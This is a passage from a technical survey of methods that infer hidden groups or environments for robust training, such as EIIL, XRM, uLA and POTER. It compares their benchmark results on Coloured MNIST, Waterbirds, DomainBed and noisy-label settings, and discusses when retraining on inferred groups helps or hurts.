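EIIL tries to do without this record. In *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, published in 2021, Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel reverse the roles in IRM. IRM takes the environments as given and looks for features that are invariant across them. EIIL takes a trained model as given and looks for the environments across which it is least invariant. It has three steps:

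1. Train a first model $\tilde\Phi$, usually by ERM, and freeze it.
2. Give each training example $i$ a probability $q_i(1)$ of belonging to environment 1 and $q_i(2) = 1 - q_i(1)$ of belonging to environment 2. Adjust these probabilities to make IRM's penalty for the frozen model as large as possible:

$$\max_{q}\ \sum_{e \in \{1,2\}} \Big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i(e)\,\ell\big(w \cdot \tilde\Phi(x_i),\, y_i\big) \Big\|$$

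3. Assign each example to an environment at random according to its probabilities, then train a final model from scratch with IRM, Group DRO or another method that uses environments.

### Why the worst split is the error set

Creager and colleagues prove that if the first model uses only colour, the split that most violates invariance puts the images whose colour agrees with the label in one environment and the rest in the other. They measure the violation by how much the probability of a label, given the colour, differs between environments. In the original Coloured MNIST environments, the label that usually goes with a colour has a probability of 0.8 in one and 0.9 in the other, a difference of 0.1. In the new split, the probabilities are 1 and 0, so the difference is 1, the largest possible.

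A model that classifies by colour alone gets every image in the first environment right and every image in the second wrong. The second environment is therefore the model's error set, which is the set JTT upweights.

With two classes, the formula in step 2 leads to the error set for any first model. The derivative of an example's loss with respect to $w$ is negative if the model classifies the example correctly, because more confidence would lower the loss, and positive if the model is wrong. The formula adds up the derivatives within each environment and takes the size of each total. Positive and negative derivatives in the same environment cancel, so the result is largest when all the correctly classified examples are in one environment and the misclassified ones are in the other. For a colour-only model with 85% confidence, the result is 0.44 for this split and 0.087 for the original environments.

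The cancellation also rules out a useless split, in which all images with one label go in the first environment and all those with the other label go in the second. This split would change the probabilities from 1 to 0 just as sharply, but it would make shape look as unstable as colour, leaving the final model no stable feature to use. The objective in step 2 is zero for this split, because the model's correct and incorrect predictions cancel within each label.

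The error-set split can teach the final model to use shape only if shape predicts the label equally well on both sides. It does, because Arjovsky and colleagues choose the colour from the noisy label without looking at the digit. Whether colour agrees with the label is therefore independent of whether shape does. Of the 50,000 training images, colour agrees in about 42,500, and shape agrees in 31,875 of those, or 75%. Colour disagrees in the other 7,500, and shape agrees in 5,625 of those, again 75%. These are the accuracies of the two rules under both ways of dividing the data:

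| Rule | Original environment 1 | Original environment 2 | Colour agrees | Colour disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow colour | 80% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Follow shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

In the worst case over the original environments, predicting from colour is 80% accurate and predicting from shape is 75% accurate. Over the inferred environments, the worst-case accuracy for colour drops to 0%, while shape stays at 75%. So even training with Group DRO, which failed with the original environments, now discourages relying on colour.

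All this depends on the first model having learned the spurious feature. Lin and colleagues' theorem implies that the same split would teach the final model to ignore colour even if colour were the core feature. Creager (2023) reports in *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* that EIIL fails when the labels are clean enough for ERM to learn shape.

Creager and colleagues also tested a shortcut that sorts examples by the first model's confidence and label. On Coloured MNIST and CivilComments, this amounted to separating the model's errors from its correct predictions. They note that JTT, which appeared at about the same time, starts with the same step. JTT then upweights the errors, while EIIL passes both sets, as environments, to a method that compares them.

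### EIIL's results

The main results from 2021 are below. Results in the last column are based on the original environments for Coloured MNIST and human group labels for the other two datasets.

| Dataset | Measure | ERM | EIIL | Known environments or groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | Test accuracy | 13.8% | 68.4% | 65.5% (IRM) |
| Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% (Group DRO) |
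| CivilComments | Worst-group accuracy | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% (Group DRO) |

On Coloured MNIST, EIIL beats IRM by about as much as results vary between runs, so the inferred environments are at least as good as the original ones but not clearly better. Splitting by errors alone did equally well, at 69.0%. EIIL also reused IRM's published settings, and Krueger and colleagues warn that some results on this dataset came from tuning on the test set.

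With its default setting, Learning from Failure (LfF) scored a much higher 90.0% on the same test set, but it had learned to predict the opposite of what the colour suggested, which is right 90% of the time in the test environment. Shape can predict only 75% of the labels, and LfF's training accuracy was 15.0%. A high score on a test set with a reversed correlation therefore does not prove that a model uses the core feature.

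On Waterbirds, EIIL used Group DRO for the final model and closed about three-quarters of the gap between ERM and Group DRO with true groups. Average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 96.9%. EIIL trained the first model for a single pass over the data, and training it for longer made the results worse, as it does for JTT. Inferring the environments added 0.4% to the training time. The final model used settings that Sagawa and colleagues had tuned on group-labelled validation data.

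On CivilComments, tuning EIIL by worst-group validation accuracy selected a first model that gave every comment the same label. That model misclassified exactly the comments in the other class, so EIIL became Group DRO with classes as groups. The result therefore has little to do with inferring hidden groups.

Creager and colleagues also built a dataset from US census records to test whether EIIL improves worst-group performance without group labels. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They resampled the training data so that 94% of people in two of four groups defined by race and sex had high incomes, and only 6% in the other two, and then reversed these rates in the test data. ERM's test accuracy was 31.1%. To find out how much each stage of EIIL contributes, they replaced the inferred environments with random ones in one experiment and removed IRM's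 penalty in another:

| Environments | IRM penalty | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Yes | 17.6% |
| Inferred | No | 69.2% |
| Inferred | Yes | 79.8% |

Without the penalty, the inferred environments only change the weights of the examples, because each environment counts equally whatever its size. This reweighting resembles JTT's upweighting and accounts for most of the improvement. Adding the penalty to enforce invariance contributed another 10.6 points. These figures are optimistic, since up to 20 combinations of settings could be tried on the test data for each method.

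### The same objectives in fairness research

The idea of searching for the worst split came from research on fairness when people's demographic groups are unknown. Creager and colleagues list the objectives that fairness research shares with domain generalisation, where environments take the place of demographic groups.

| What training tries to achieve | Categories known | Domain generalisation or robustness | Fairness |
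|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average loss in every category | Yes | REx | Equal risk across groups |
| Lowest possible loss in the worst category | Yes | Group DRO | None listed |
| Lowest possible loss under the worst reweighting of the examples | No | DRO | Fairness without demographics |
| Same expected label, given the features, in every category | Yes | IRM | Group sufficiency |
| Same expected label, given the features, in every category | No | EIIL | EIIL |
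| Same predictions, for examples with the same label, in every category | Yes | Feature matching within each label | Equalised odds |
| Predicted rates that match actual rates, at each score, in every category | No | None listed | Multicalibration |

Group sufficiency is IRM's invariance condition applied to a score. If a model gives people a 70% risk of some outcome, 70% of those people in each demographic group should have that outcome. Equalised odds instead requires the model's error rate to be the same in each group among people with the same actual outcome.

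Like EIIL, methods for fairness without demographics, such as Hashimoto and colleagues', do not use group labels. These fairness methods give more weight to examples with high losses, while EIIL compares how features relate to the label in different parts of the data. This difference had a large effect on Coloured MNIST, where a quarter of the labels are noise. EIIL scored 68.4%, while adversarially reweighted learning, a later fairness method that trains a second model to set the weights, scored 20.7%. On the census data, EIIL's predicted probabilities were also closer to the actual rates in the reversed test set.

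Krueger and colleagues point out that equal losses are the goal in fairness research, while REx uses them as a means of generalising to new environments. A method that succeeds at fairness may not be enough for generalisation, or the reverse. Creager and colleagues caution that a new training algorithm may not be able to undo unfairness that comes from the choice of what to predict or from how the data was collected.

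## Do inferred groups help on domains that were absent from training?

The evidence that inferred groups help on unseen domains is much weaker than the evidence that they improve worst-group accuracy, partly because even true domain labels rarely help on unseen domains. A method that can't beat ERM using true labels for which images are photographs and which are sketches is unlikely to gain much from inferred labels.

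### What true domain labels are worth

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured the value of true labels in 2020 with DomainBed, a shared test suite for domain generalisation. DomainBed trains on all domains but one, tests on the one held out, and repeats this for every domain. For each method and held-out domain, they tried 20 random combinations of settings. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, which meant training 45,900 networks.

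Since the hidden domain is off limits, it isn't obvious how to choose among the 20 combinations. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules, the last of which is impossible in practice. These are average accuracies on the hidden domains of seven datasets:

| Settings chosen by accuracy on | ERM | IRM | Group DRO over domains | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 67.0% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 67.2% (CORAL) |
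| Each training domain, left out in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 64.7% (MMD) |
| Images from the hidden domain | 68.9% | 69.2% | 68.4% | 69.4% (MMD) |

MMD, like CORAL, matches the distribution of features across domains. No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any rule. ERM also beat the best published results on four of the datasets, including PACS (photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches), where it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning explain this. Earlier papers had compared their methods with a weak baseline, as happened with JTT.

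The choice of rule mattered most on Coloured MNIST. IRM was level with ERM there under the first rule, but scored 70.2% to ERM's 58.5% when the settings were chosen using the hidden domain, so some settings did make IRM rely less on colour.

Results on medical data were similar. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, compared eight algorithms, including ERM, on chest X-rays from four sites and intensive-care records from four regions. None of the other seven consistently beat ERM on the X-rays. The researchers also added spurious features to the data, such as a copy of the label that was wrong more often in some environments than in others. Some methods then beat ERM slightly, but only when the added feature was strongly correlated with the label.

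The finding has lasted, though newer papers mostly cite it without retesting it. *What's in a Latent?* (Thomas and Ghadiyaram, 2025) states that most methods still do worse than ERM under rigorous evaluation, citing the DomainBed paper. *FML-bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, uses DomainBed's ERM on Coloured MNIST as the baseline for agents to improve.

### XRM's environments on DomainBed

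Pezeshki and colleagues tested XRM's inferred environments on five DomainBed datasets. They used CORAL as the final training method because it had the best record of any single-model method in the suite. CORAL received either the human domain labels or XRM's two environments, while ERM received neither. The table gives accuracy averaged over the hidden domains, and accuracy on the worst of them:

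| Dataset | ERM, average | CORAL with human labels, average | CORAL with XRM, average | ERM, worst | CORAL with human labels, worst | CORAL with XRM, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 78.0% | 77.9% | 77.7% | 64.9% | 65.0% | 66.2% |
| PACS | 83.4% | 85.0% | 83.8% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 77.3% |
| Office-Home | 65.5% | 67.7% | 67.0% | 52.3% | 53.6% | 53.9% |
| TerraIncognita | 47.0% | 48.5% | 49.6% | 34.6% | 37.2% | 38.0% |
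| DomainNet | 31.7% | 42.0% | 35.9% | 9.3% | 13.3% | 11.6% |
| Mean of the five | 61.1% | 64.2% | 62.8% | 46.7% | 49.3% | 49.4% |

On the worst domain, the inferred environments match the human labels on every dataset except DomainNet, where their accuracy is 1.7 points lower. Their average accuracy is within about a point of that with human labels on the first four datasets, but six points lower on DomainNet, which has 345 classes and six styles of image. Pezeshki and colleagues give no error bars for this test, so gaps of a point or less could be noise.

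Accuracy fell on some domains, which the averages don't show. On PACS, XRM's environments raised accuracy on sketches from 72.6% to 79.2%, but lowered it on art paintings from 84.7% to 81.9% and on cartoons from 80.7% to 77.3%. The human labels raised accuracy on sketches nearly as much without lowering it on the other two.

The gains over ERM also depend on an ERM baseline that is weaker than the one Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reported for DomainBed. Theirs averages 63.8% on these five datasets, a point above CORAL with XRM and 0.4 points below CORAL with human labels. Most of the difference between the two ERM baselines comes from DomainNet, where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's scored 41.2% and Pezeshki and colleagues' scored 31.7%.

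One possible cause is the amount of data each method processed. By default, DomainBed's code draws 32 images from every training domain at each of about 5,000 steps. If Pezeshki and colleagues kept this default, each step on DomainNet used five batches for CORAL with human labels, two for CORAL with XRM, and one for ERM on the pooled data. Over the full run, ERM would have processed about 160,000 images, from a dataset of 587,000, and CORAL with human labels about 800,000. The three accuracies rise with the number of batches per step. If this is the cause, the DomainNet results are weak evidence about the quality of the inferred environments.

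A control experiment on PACS gives better evidence that XRM's split is informative. CORAL with randomly assigned environments scored 71.6% on the worst domain, slightly below ERM and almost six points below CORAL with XRM. Yet XRM hardly recovered the human domains. Pezeshki and colleagues measured the agreement by normalised mutual information, which for an inferred split $U$ and a human one $V$ is

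$$\text{NMI}(U,V) = \frac{2\,I(U;V)}{H(U)+H(V)}$$

where $I$ is the mutual information and $H$ the entropy. It is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. With photographs as the hidden domain, it ranged from 0.37 for houses down to 0 for dogs. One environment contained 97% of the painted houses, 42% of the cartoon houses and none of the sketched ones. All the dogs, whatever their style, were in a single environment. XRM splits examples by how hard they are to classify, and this evidently helped CORAL even where it had little to do with style.

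### Clustering images by style

Domain generalisation has its own way of guessing labels, which looks for differences in appearance instead of mistakes. Matsuura and Harada (2019), in *Domain Generalization Using a Mixture of Multiple Latent Domains*, start from the observation that images collected from the web mix photographs, drawings and close-ups without any record of which is which. They assume that an image's style reveals its domain. Their method repeats these steps in every pass over the data:

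1. For each image, compute the mean and standard deviation of every channel in some of the network's early layers. These statistics capture style, like the Gram matrices that Roburin and colleagues clustered.
2. Sort the images into clusters with k-means and use the clusters as pseudo-domain labels.
3. Renumber the clusters to agree as closely as possible with those of the previous pass, since k-means numbers them arbitrarily.
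4. Train a discriminator to predict an image's cluster from the network's final features, and train the network to classify the image while making the discriminator fail.

The choice of early layers matters because clusters of the final features would tend to follow the class, and step 4 removes domain information from those features. Matsuura and Harada report that their clusters gave better accuracy than the human domain labels. Their experiments came before DomainBed's stronger ERM baseline and used AlexNet and ResNet-18, which have fewer layers than DomainBed's ResNet-50. *Granular Ball Guided Stable Latent Domain Discovery for Domain-General Crowd Counting* (2026) still uses this recipe, finding new pseudo-domains in each pass and renumbering them in the same way, but with a more elaborate clustering step.

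Hiding the style is risky when style and label are correlated. Suppose the clusters in Coloured MNIST follow colour exactly. In the pooled data, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time and shape 75% of the time, so one of the two shapes appears in 0.85 × 0.75 + 0.15 × 0.25 = 67.5% of the images in one cluster and 32.5% of those in the other. The discriminator could then use shape to predict colour. To prevent this, the network would have to discard part of the core feature along with the spurious one. Style clusters suit datasets such as PACS, where each style has a roughly similar mix of objects, better than they suit Waterbirds.

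Thomas and Ghadiyaram use pseudo-domains in the opposite way, to give the classifier extra information about the domain. They cluster features from a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise from pictures. The classifier receives each image's ordinary features and a representation of the centre of its cluster. The method assigns a test image from a new domain to the nearest existing cluster. Diffusion features separated the styles in PACS much better than standard ResNet-50 features did, with a normalised mutual information of 0.85 against 0.59.

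This method, GUIDE, beat ERM by 2.6 points on average over the same five DomainBed datasets, and by 4.3 on TerraIncognita. But Thomas and Ghadiyaram report each score with the number of clusters that gave the best test accuracy. In DomainBed, choosing settings on the hidden domain raised ERM's accuracy by 1.5 points on these five datasets and by 5.5 on TerraIncognita. Thomas and Ghadiyaram chose from only a few cluster numbers, so this probably raised GUIDE's scores less than a search over 20 combinations of settings would. Still, some of GUIDE's lead may come from this selection, and some from the diffusion model's much larger training set.

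Poor domain labels can be worse than none for methods that rely on them heavily. *Rethinking domain generalization in medical image segmentation* (2025) shuffled the labels recording which medical centre each scan came from, and two methods that separate the features of different centres performed worse. The paper's own method avoids the problem by treating every image as its own domain.

### Learning which environments to create

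A newer approach generates environments by altering the training data, instead of sorting the examples it already has. In October 2025, Matymov, Tran and Filippone, in *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, proposed learning a probability distribution $\Pi_\phi$ over transformations. Each transformation $\gamma$, such as a rotation or a change in how often colour matches the label, turns the training data into an environment $e(\gamma)$. The model $\theta$ and the distribution's parameters $\phi$ are trained in alternation to minimise

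$$\mathbb{E}_{\gamma\sim\Pi_\phi}\big[R^{e(\gamma)}(\theta)\big] + \eta\,\mathcal{P}(\theta;\Pi_\phi) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\Pi_\phi\,\|\,\Pi_0)$$

The first term is the average loss over the generated environments. $\mathcal{P}$ is the penalty from IRM, REx or CORAL, and a variant of the objective covers Group DRO. The last term keeps the distribution close to a fixed starting point $\Pi_0$. Without it, training could lower the loss by generating only convenient environments. Removing it cut accuracy on Coloured MNIST from 72.3% to 67.5%.

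With the full objective, the adaptive version of IRM beat ordinary IRM by 5.5 points on Coloured MNIST (72.3% against 66.8%) and by 28.4 points on rotated digits (94.2% against 65.8%). Neither result shows that the method can cope with a domain absent from training. On rotated digits, ordinary IRM was trained at 0° and 90° and tested at other angles as well, while the adaptive version learned to generate all the test angles and so trained on them. On Coloured MNIST, the learned distribution settled on environments in which colour disagrees with the label about 35% of the time. Colour then predicts the label correctly in about 65% of images and shape in 75%, so even with ERM, a model would get higher training accuracy by relying on shape than on colour.

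Matymov and colleagues acknowledge that someone also has to supply the transformations. Writing a program that varies how often colour matches the label requires knowing that colour is the spurious attribute. On Waterbirds, the adaptive version of Group DRO scored 87.8% on the worst group, compared with 86.0% for a published Group DRO result, but the adaptive version used worst-group validation accuracy for early stopping. With a smaller network, both scored 78.0%. On PACS, the three adaptive methods averaged between 83.7% and 85.3%. Matymov and colleagues list no ERM result, but DomainBed's ERM scored 85.7%.

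Their theory has the same limit. For losses between 0 and 1, it bounds the expected loss under any mix of test environments $G$ that satisfies $\mathrm{KL}(G\,\|\,\Pi_\phi) \le \rho$, with an added term of $\sqrt{\rho/2}$. If $G$ includes an environment that $\Pi_\phi$ never generates, the divergence is infinite, so the bound gives no guarantee.

### Attributes and combinations missing from training

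In group robustness, too, some test groups may have no training examples. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, rebalancing lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.4 points on datasets whose test attributes were missing from training. Pezeshki and colleagues got similar results on ImageNetBG, which tests whether a model still recognises objects when their backgrounds change. ERM scored 78.4%, and Group DRO scored 78.2% or 78.3% whether its groups came from class labels, human annotations or XRM.

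The arithmetic of reweighting explains why. To imitate a test set in which group $g$ has share $q_g$, each training example from that group gets the weight

$$w_g = \frac{q_g}{n_g/n}$$

The weight on each example in a group grows as the group's training count $n_g$ shrinks, so each of the 56 waterbirds on land can count as many examples. If a group has no training examples, its loss does not appear in the training objective at all. Group DRO has the same limitation because it takes the maximum loss over the groups it can observe. Inferring the groups more accurately can't fix this for either method.

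Missing combinations of attributes are probably common outside benchmarks. Twenty yes-or-no attributes can combine in more than a million ways, so most datasets will lack some combinations. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* tests the effect of missing combinations with photographs from MPI3D, a dataset in which a robot arm holds objects of six shapes and six colours. The task is to name the shape. In training, each shape appears in only $C$ of the six colours, though every colour appears equally often overall. The test set contains all 36 combinations in equal numbers.

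The proposed method, unsupervised logit adjustment (uLA), has three steps:

1. Pretrain a network without labels, by teaching it to recognise two altered versions of the same image as a pair.
2. Freeze this network and fit a linear classifier for the shape on top of it. This is the first model, and its prediction $\hat y_{\text{bias}}$ stands in for the unknown spurious attribute.
3. Start the final model $h$ from the pretrained network and train it with adjusted outputs:

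$$p(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(h(x)_y + \eta \log \hat p(y \mid \hat y_{\text{bias}})\big)$$

Here $\hat p(y \mid \hat y_{\text{bias}})$ estimates how often each label occurs when the first model makes a given prediction. The adjustment accounts for the information about the label in the first model's prediction, so $h$ has to learn the rest. If 95% of the birds that the first model classifies as landbirds are landbirds, the adjustment favours the landbird label by log(0.95/0.05) = 2.9 at $\eta = 1$. For a waterbird in this group, $h$ has to overcome that difference using evidence from the bird. In use, $h$ predicts without the adjustment.

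On MPI3D, the accuracies over all combinations were:

| Colours per shape in training | Test images from combinations seen in training | ERM | JTT | Group DRO, true colours | uLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 31.9% | 31.9% | 31.2% | 59.6% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 47.7% | 48.9% | 46.0% | 80.5% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 71.9% | 67.8% | 69.7% | 91.1% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 83.1% | 83.3% | 82.2% | 98.1% |

ERM, JTT and Group DRO mostly score about what a model would get if it classified every familiar combination of shape and colour correctly and every new one wrongly. On the new combinations, that is worse than guessing, which would be right for one in six. This is probably because some colours never appear with some shapes in the training data. If no training cube is blue, a model can learn that blue things are never cubes, and it will then misclassify every blue cube. JTT cannot correct this, because no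 training image contradicts the rule and so none can enter the error set. Group DRO is given the true colours, but it has no blue cubes to train on either.

With three colours per shape, uLA must have classified at least 61% of the new combinations correctly. This is an improvement, but the inferred groups were not responsible for it. A separate test compared uLA with the same training using the true attribute. The gap was small on CelebA and on a version of CIFAR-10 with texture noise, so the first model had recovered the spurious attribute well there. The gap was large on MPI3D, where the paper attributes uLA's improvement over the other methods to the pretraining. Its figures support this. With three colours per shape, a linear classifier on the pretrained features scored 66.1%, more than half of the way from ERM's 47.7% to uLA's 80.5%.

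An earlier method that also adjusts the outputs, but without this pretraining, scored 94.6% with five colours per shape, well above ERM's 83.1%, although the text groups it with the methods that failed. With two to four colours, it did no better than ERM. Adjusting the outputs may therefore be enough when few combinations are missing.

When a group is absent from training, generalisation to it has to come from something other than how the examples are weighted. It can come from a representation that already separates shape from colour, learned from unlabelled or much broader data, or from augmentation, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe as a way of removing features. For example, randomly recolouring the objects would stop colour from ruling out any shape. Zaazou and Thomas did this for Waterbirds by pasting in backgrounds, but they had to know that the background was the feature to remove.

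## When does retraining on inferred groups make a model worse?

In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, JTT had lower worst-group accuracy than ERM on five of the 12 datasets when no method had group labels. The gap was much larger than the variation between runs on CelebA, CivilComments (51.0% for JTT against 63.2% for ERM) and the MIMIC-CXR chest X-rays (64.9% against 68.6%). Such drops in accuracy have several possible causes, some of which a team can anticipate.

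### When the core feature is easier to learn

Methods that guess groups from a model's mistakes treat whatever the model learned first as spurious. Pezeshki and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption is wrong, using four versions of the coloured digits. Colour is easier to learn than shape in all four, but it is the core feature in only two. In the test data, the spurious feature agrees with the label 10% of the time.

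| Version | Core feature | Shape agrees with label in training | Colour agrees with label in training | ERM | XRM with Group DRO | Core feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMNIST | Shape | 75% | 85% | 37% | 71% | 75% |
| Inverse CMNIST | Shape | 85% | 75% | 67% | 82% | 85% |
| Inverse MCOLOR | Colour | 85% | 75% | 75% | 40% | 75% |
| MCOLOR | Colour | 75% | 85% | 85% | 57% | 85% |

XRM does better than ERM when shape is the core feature and worse when colour is. By Lin and colleagues' theorem, nobody can use the pooled training data to tell CMNIST from MCOLOR, or the two inverse versions from each other. The choice between ERM and XRM therefore depends on how likely the harder feature is to be the core one. On CMNIST and MCOLOR, XRM gains 34 points if shape is core and loses 28 if colour is, so its expected accuracy is higher than ERM's if the probability that shape is core exceeds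 45%. On the inverse pair, it gains 15 points or loses 35, so the threshold rises to 70%.

The losses could be larger than they appear from these scores. A model has to follow shape almost every time to reach 71% on CMNIST, and such a model would score only about 15% on MCOLOR. EIIL scored 17.8% on MCOLOR in Lin and colleagues' experiment, but XRM scored 57%. ERM's scores don't match within the pairs either. Differences in tuning or in how the images were made probably led the same method to learn different features from data that should be equivalent.

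*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* reports a related experiment that varied the share of wrong labels in Coloured MNIST to change what EIIL's first model learned. Colour agrees with the recorded label in 85% of training images at every noise level, because the dataset's makers choose the colour after adding the noise. Shape agrees in 75% of images at the standard noise level of 25%, and in 95% at a noise level of 5%.

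With more than 20% noise, EIIL matched or beat IRM trained on the original environments. Between 10% and 20%, it did worse than IRM but better than ERM. Below 10%, ERM did well and EIIL failed. Replacing the first model with a rule that used only colour made EIIL do well at every noise level, so the failure came from the first model.

At 5% noise, a first model that predicts from shape is wrong on the 5% of images whose shape disagrees with the label. These errors form one inferred environment, and the remaining images form the other. Shape agrees with the label in 0% of the first environment and 100% of the second, while colour agrees in 85% of both. A method that selects features with a stable relationship to the label will therefore keep colour and discard shape.

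EIIL still beat ERM between 10% and 15% noise, even though shape was a better predictor than colour in that range. ERM probably still relied partly on colour because colour is easier to learn.

### What a team can check beforehand

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* suggests choosing the first model using validation data with the kind of shift expected in use, such as images from another hospital. The second stage needs a first model that relies on something that does not carry over to the shifted data. A sharp drop in accuracy between the training data and the shifted data suggests that a model does this.

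This check can distinguish cases that look the same in the pooled training data. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, ERM's accuracy fell sharply from training to testing on Coloured MNIST but only slightly on MCOLOR. A small drop is a good reason to keep the ERM model. A large drop is harder to interpret because it could also come from test images unlike any in training, a problem that reweighting the training examples cannot fix.

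A person can also inspect the inferred groups. When Pezeshki and colleagues ran XRM on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs without group labels, the planes it classified easily were mostly in blue skies and the deer mostly on green landscapes. The misclassified images were less typical. A non-expert can tell that these backgrounds don't define the classes, but judging tissue samples or chest X-rays would take an expert, who might still not recognise the feature that separates the groups.

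### When the labels are wrong

Mislabelled examples enter the error set along with minority examples, and on an unbalanced dataset they can easily outnumber them. If 30% of the labels in Waterbirds are flipped at random and the first model uses only the background, it will misclassify about 1,530 of the 4,795 training images. Only about 170 of those will be correctly labelled minority images. About 1,050 of the land images labelled "waterbird" will show landbirds, and only 39 will show waterbirds.

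JTT's usual upweighting factor of 100 would then give 98% of the weight on land images to those labelled "waterbird". The final model would learn the reverse of the original correlation and misclassify most landbirds on land.

Jo and colleagues compared several methods under this kind of noise in October 2026. The results for JTT come from the 2022 paper that introduced END, which oversamples examples according to a model's uncertainty. KNN-RAD corrects each label by a vote among the most similar examples and then retrains the last layer. POTER is Jo and colleagues' own method. The worst-group accuracies were:

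| Method | Waterbirds, no added noise | Waterbirds, 10% | Waterbirds, 30% | CelebA, no added noise | CelebA, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 84.6% | 56.5% | 2.7% | 82.2% | 15.1% |
| AFR | 88.3% | 58.7% | 52.9% | 80.9% | 58.8% |
| Group DRO, human group labels | 90.6% | 72.9% | 52.2% | 89.3% | 54.8% |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0% | 82.4% | 68.9% | 83.9% | 70.2% |
| END | 82.8% | 84.2% | 81.8% | 82.6% | 77.8% |
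| POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 85.3% | 90.4% | 78.2% |

We would expect a score like JTT's 2.7% from a reversed correlation. With an upweighting factor of 1, JTT is the same as ERM, so a score this low probably also reflects settings that suited cleaner data. Group DRO lost 38 points on Waterbirds even with human group labels, so better guesses at the groups would not solve the problem. Wrong class labels raise the losses that Group DRO uses to set its weights.

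### Weighting examples by optimal transport

POTER does not use a first model's mistakes. It compares the training data with a reference set of validation examples that have human group labels. Optimal transport finds the cheapest way to move one collection of points onto another, where the cost here is the squared distance between image features from a network pretrained on ImageNet. The method has four steps:

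1. Build the reference set. For standard Waterbirds, this is the 599 validation images of landbirds on water and waterbirds on land.
2. Within each class, find the cheapest way to transport the training images onto the reference images.
3. For each training image $i$, compute $f_i$, which measures how much the total cost would rise if the image had slightly more weight.
4. Train a single model by ERM, with each image weighted by

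$$w_i = \frac{\exp(-f_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(-f_j/\tau)}$$

The constant $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights are. On Waterbirds, the average weight was 10.19 for waterbirds on land and 0.31 for landbirds on land, where uniform weighting would give every image a weight of 1. A landbird on land that is mislabelled "waterbird" gets little weight because it doesn't look like the waterbirds in the reference set, whereas JTT would upweight it.

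Distance to the reference set is not enough to set the weights well. When Jo and colleagues based the weights on each image's nearest reference images, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 76.7%, compared with 90.9% for optimal transport. Many similar training images can all be close to the same few reference images, but with optimal transport they have to share a limited amount of reference weight.

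Noise can also be concentrated in the minority groups. Jo and colleagues flipped up to 60% of the labels in those groups only. On Waterbirds, 60% of the minority is just 144 images, or 3% of the training set, so the overall noise rate would look harmless. As the rate in the minority groups rose from 10% to 60%, KNN-RAD's worst-group accuracy fell from 88.1% to 7.5%, and POTER's from 90.0% to 78.3%. On CelebA, KNN-RAD fell from 79.4% to 63.7% and POTER from 90.6% to 84.8%. KNN-RAD probably fails because an image's neighbours are often from the same minority group, and once most of their labels are wrong, the vote changes correct labels into wrong ones.

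POTER suits teams that already have some reliable group labels. It needs only a few, and with about 60 reference images it still reached 89.8% on Waterbirds without added noise. It also tolerated errors in the reference set, scoring 82.5% when 30% of the reference labels were flipped. But it does not address groups that are missing from the validation data. On CivilComments at 30% noise, it scored 63.1%, about the same as AFR (63.3%) and KNN-RAD (62.9%). Jo and colleagues attribute the similar scores to the dataset's main problem being a shortage of toxic comments, which balancing the classes already addresses.

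Jo and colleagues also chose the reference set according to the noise. They used equal numbers of majority and minority examples from each class when the noise was spread evenly over the data, and only minority examples when it was in the minority groups. A team with real data may not know which kind of noise it has, and therefore which reference set to use.

A version of POTER that uses no group labels scored 89.3% on Waterbirds without added noise. Its reference was the whole validation set, which has balanced backgrounds. If the validation data had the same mix of groups as the training data, transport would give the minority no special weight.

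### When there are several spurious features

Upweighting the exceptions to one spurious feature does not discourage a model from using another, and can even encourage it. Suppose that rulers and ink markings both tend to appear beside malignant skin lesions, and that the presence or absence of a ruler matches the diagnosis in 95% of photographs. Ink matches it in 90% of those photographs and in 99% of the remaining 5%, perhaps because clinicians who don't use a ruler mark the skin instead. Overall, ink matches the diagnosis 90.5% of the time. If the first model relies on the ruler and retraining gives the exceptions to the ruler half of the total weight, the ruler will match the diagnosis in only half of the weighted data, but ink will match it in 94.5%.

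Group inference can also pick up accidental cues in real data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (April 2026) used SpRAy to look for a colour difference between tissue images from two hospitals. SpRAy instead grouped the images by a black bar that happened to appear only in healthy samples. In a small subset of CelebA, it grouped faces by background colour rather than by gender, the intended spurious attribute. Retraining on such groups might correct for the accidental cue and leave the more important one in place.

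On UrbanCars, which has two spurious attributes, ExMap's inferred groups helped less than human labels for both attributes did. Early methods for this setting include one based on multi-objective optimisation, proposed by Kim, Kang and colleagues in 2024, and AGRO, which searches for groups on which a model makes many errors. Most evidence, including that from the reproducibility study, still comes from datasets with one designated spurious attribute.

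### An independent test of guessed groups

The reproducibility study ran each correction method twice, once with true group labels and once with labels inferred by SpRAy. The conditions were deliberately hard. Most datasets had 800 training and 200 validation images, with only eight training and two validation images in each minority group.

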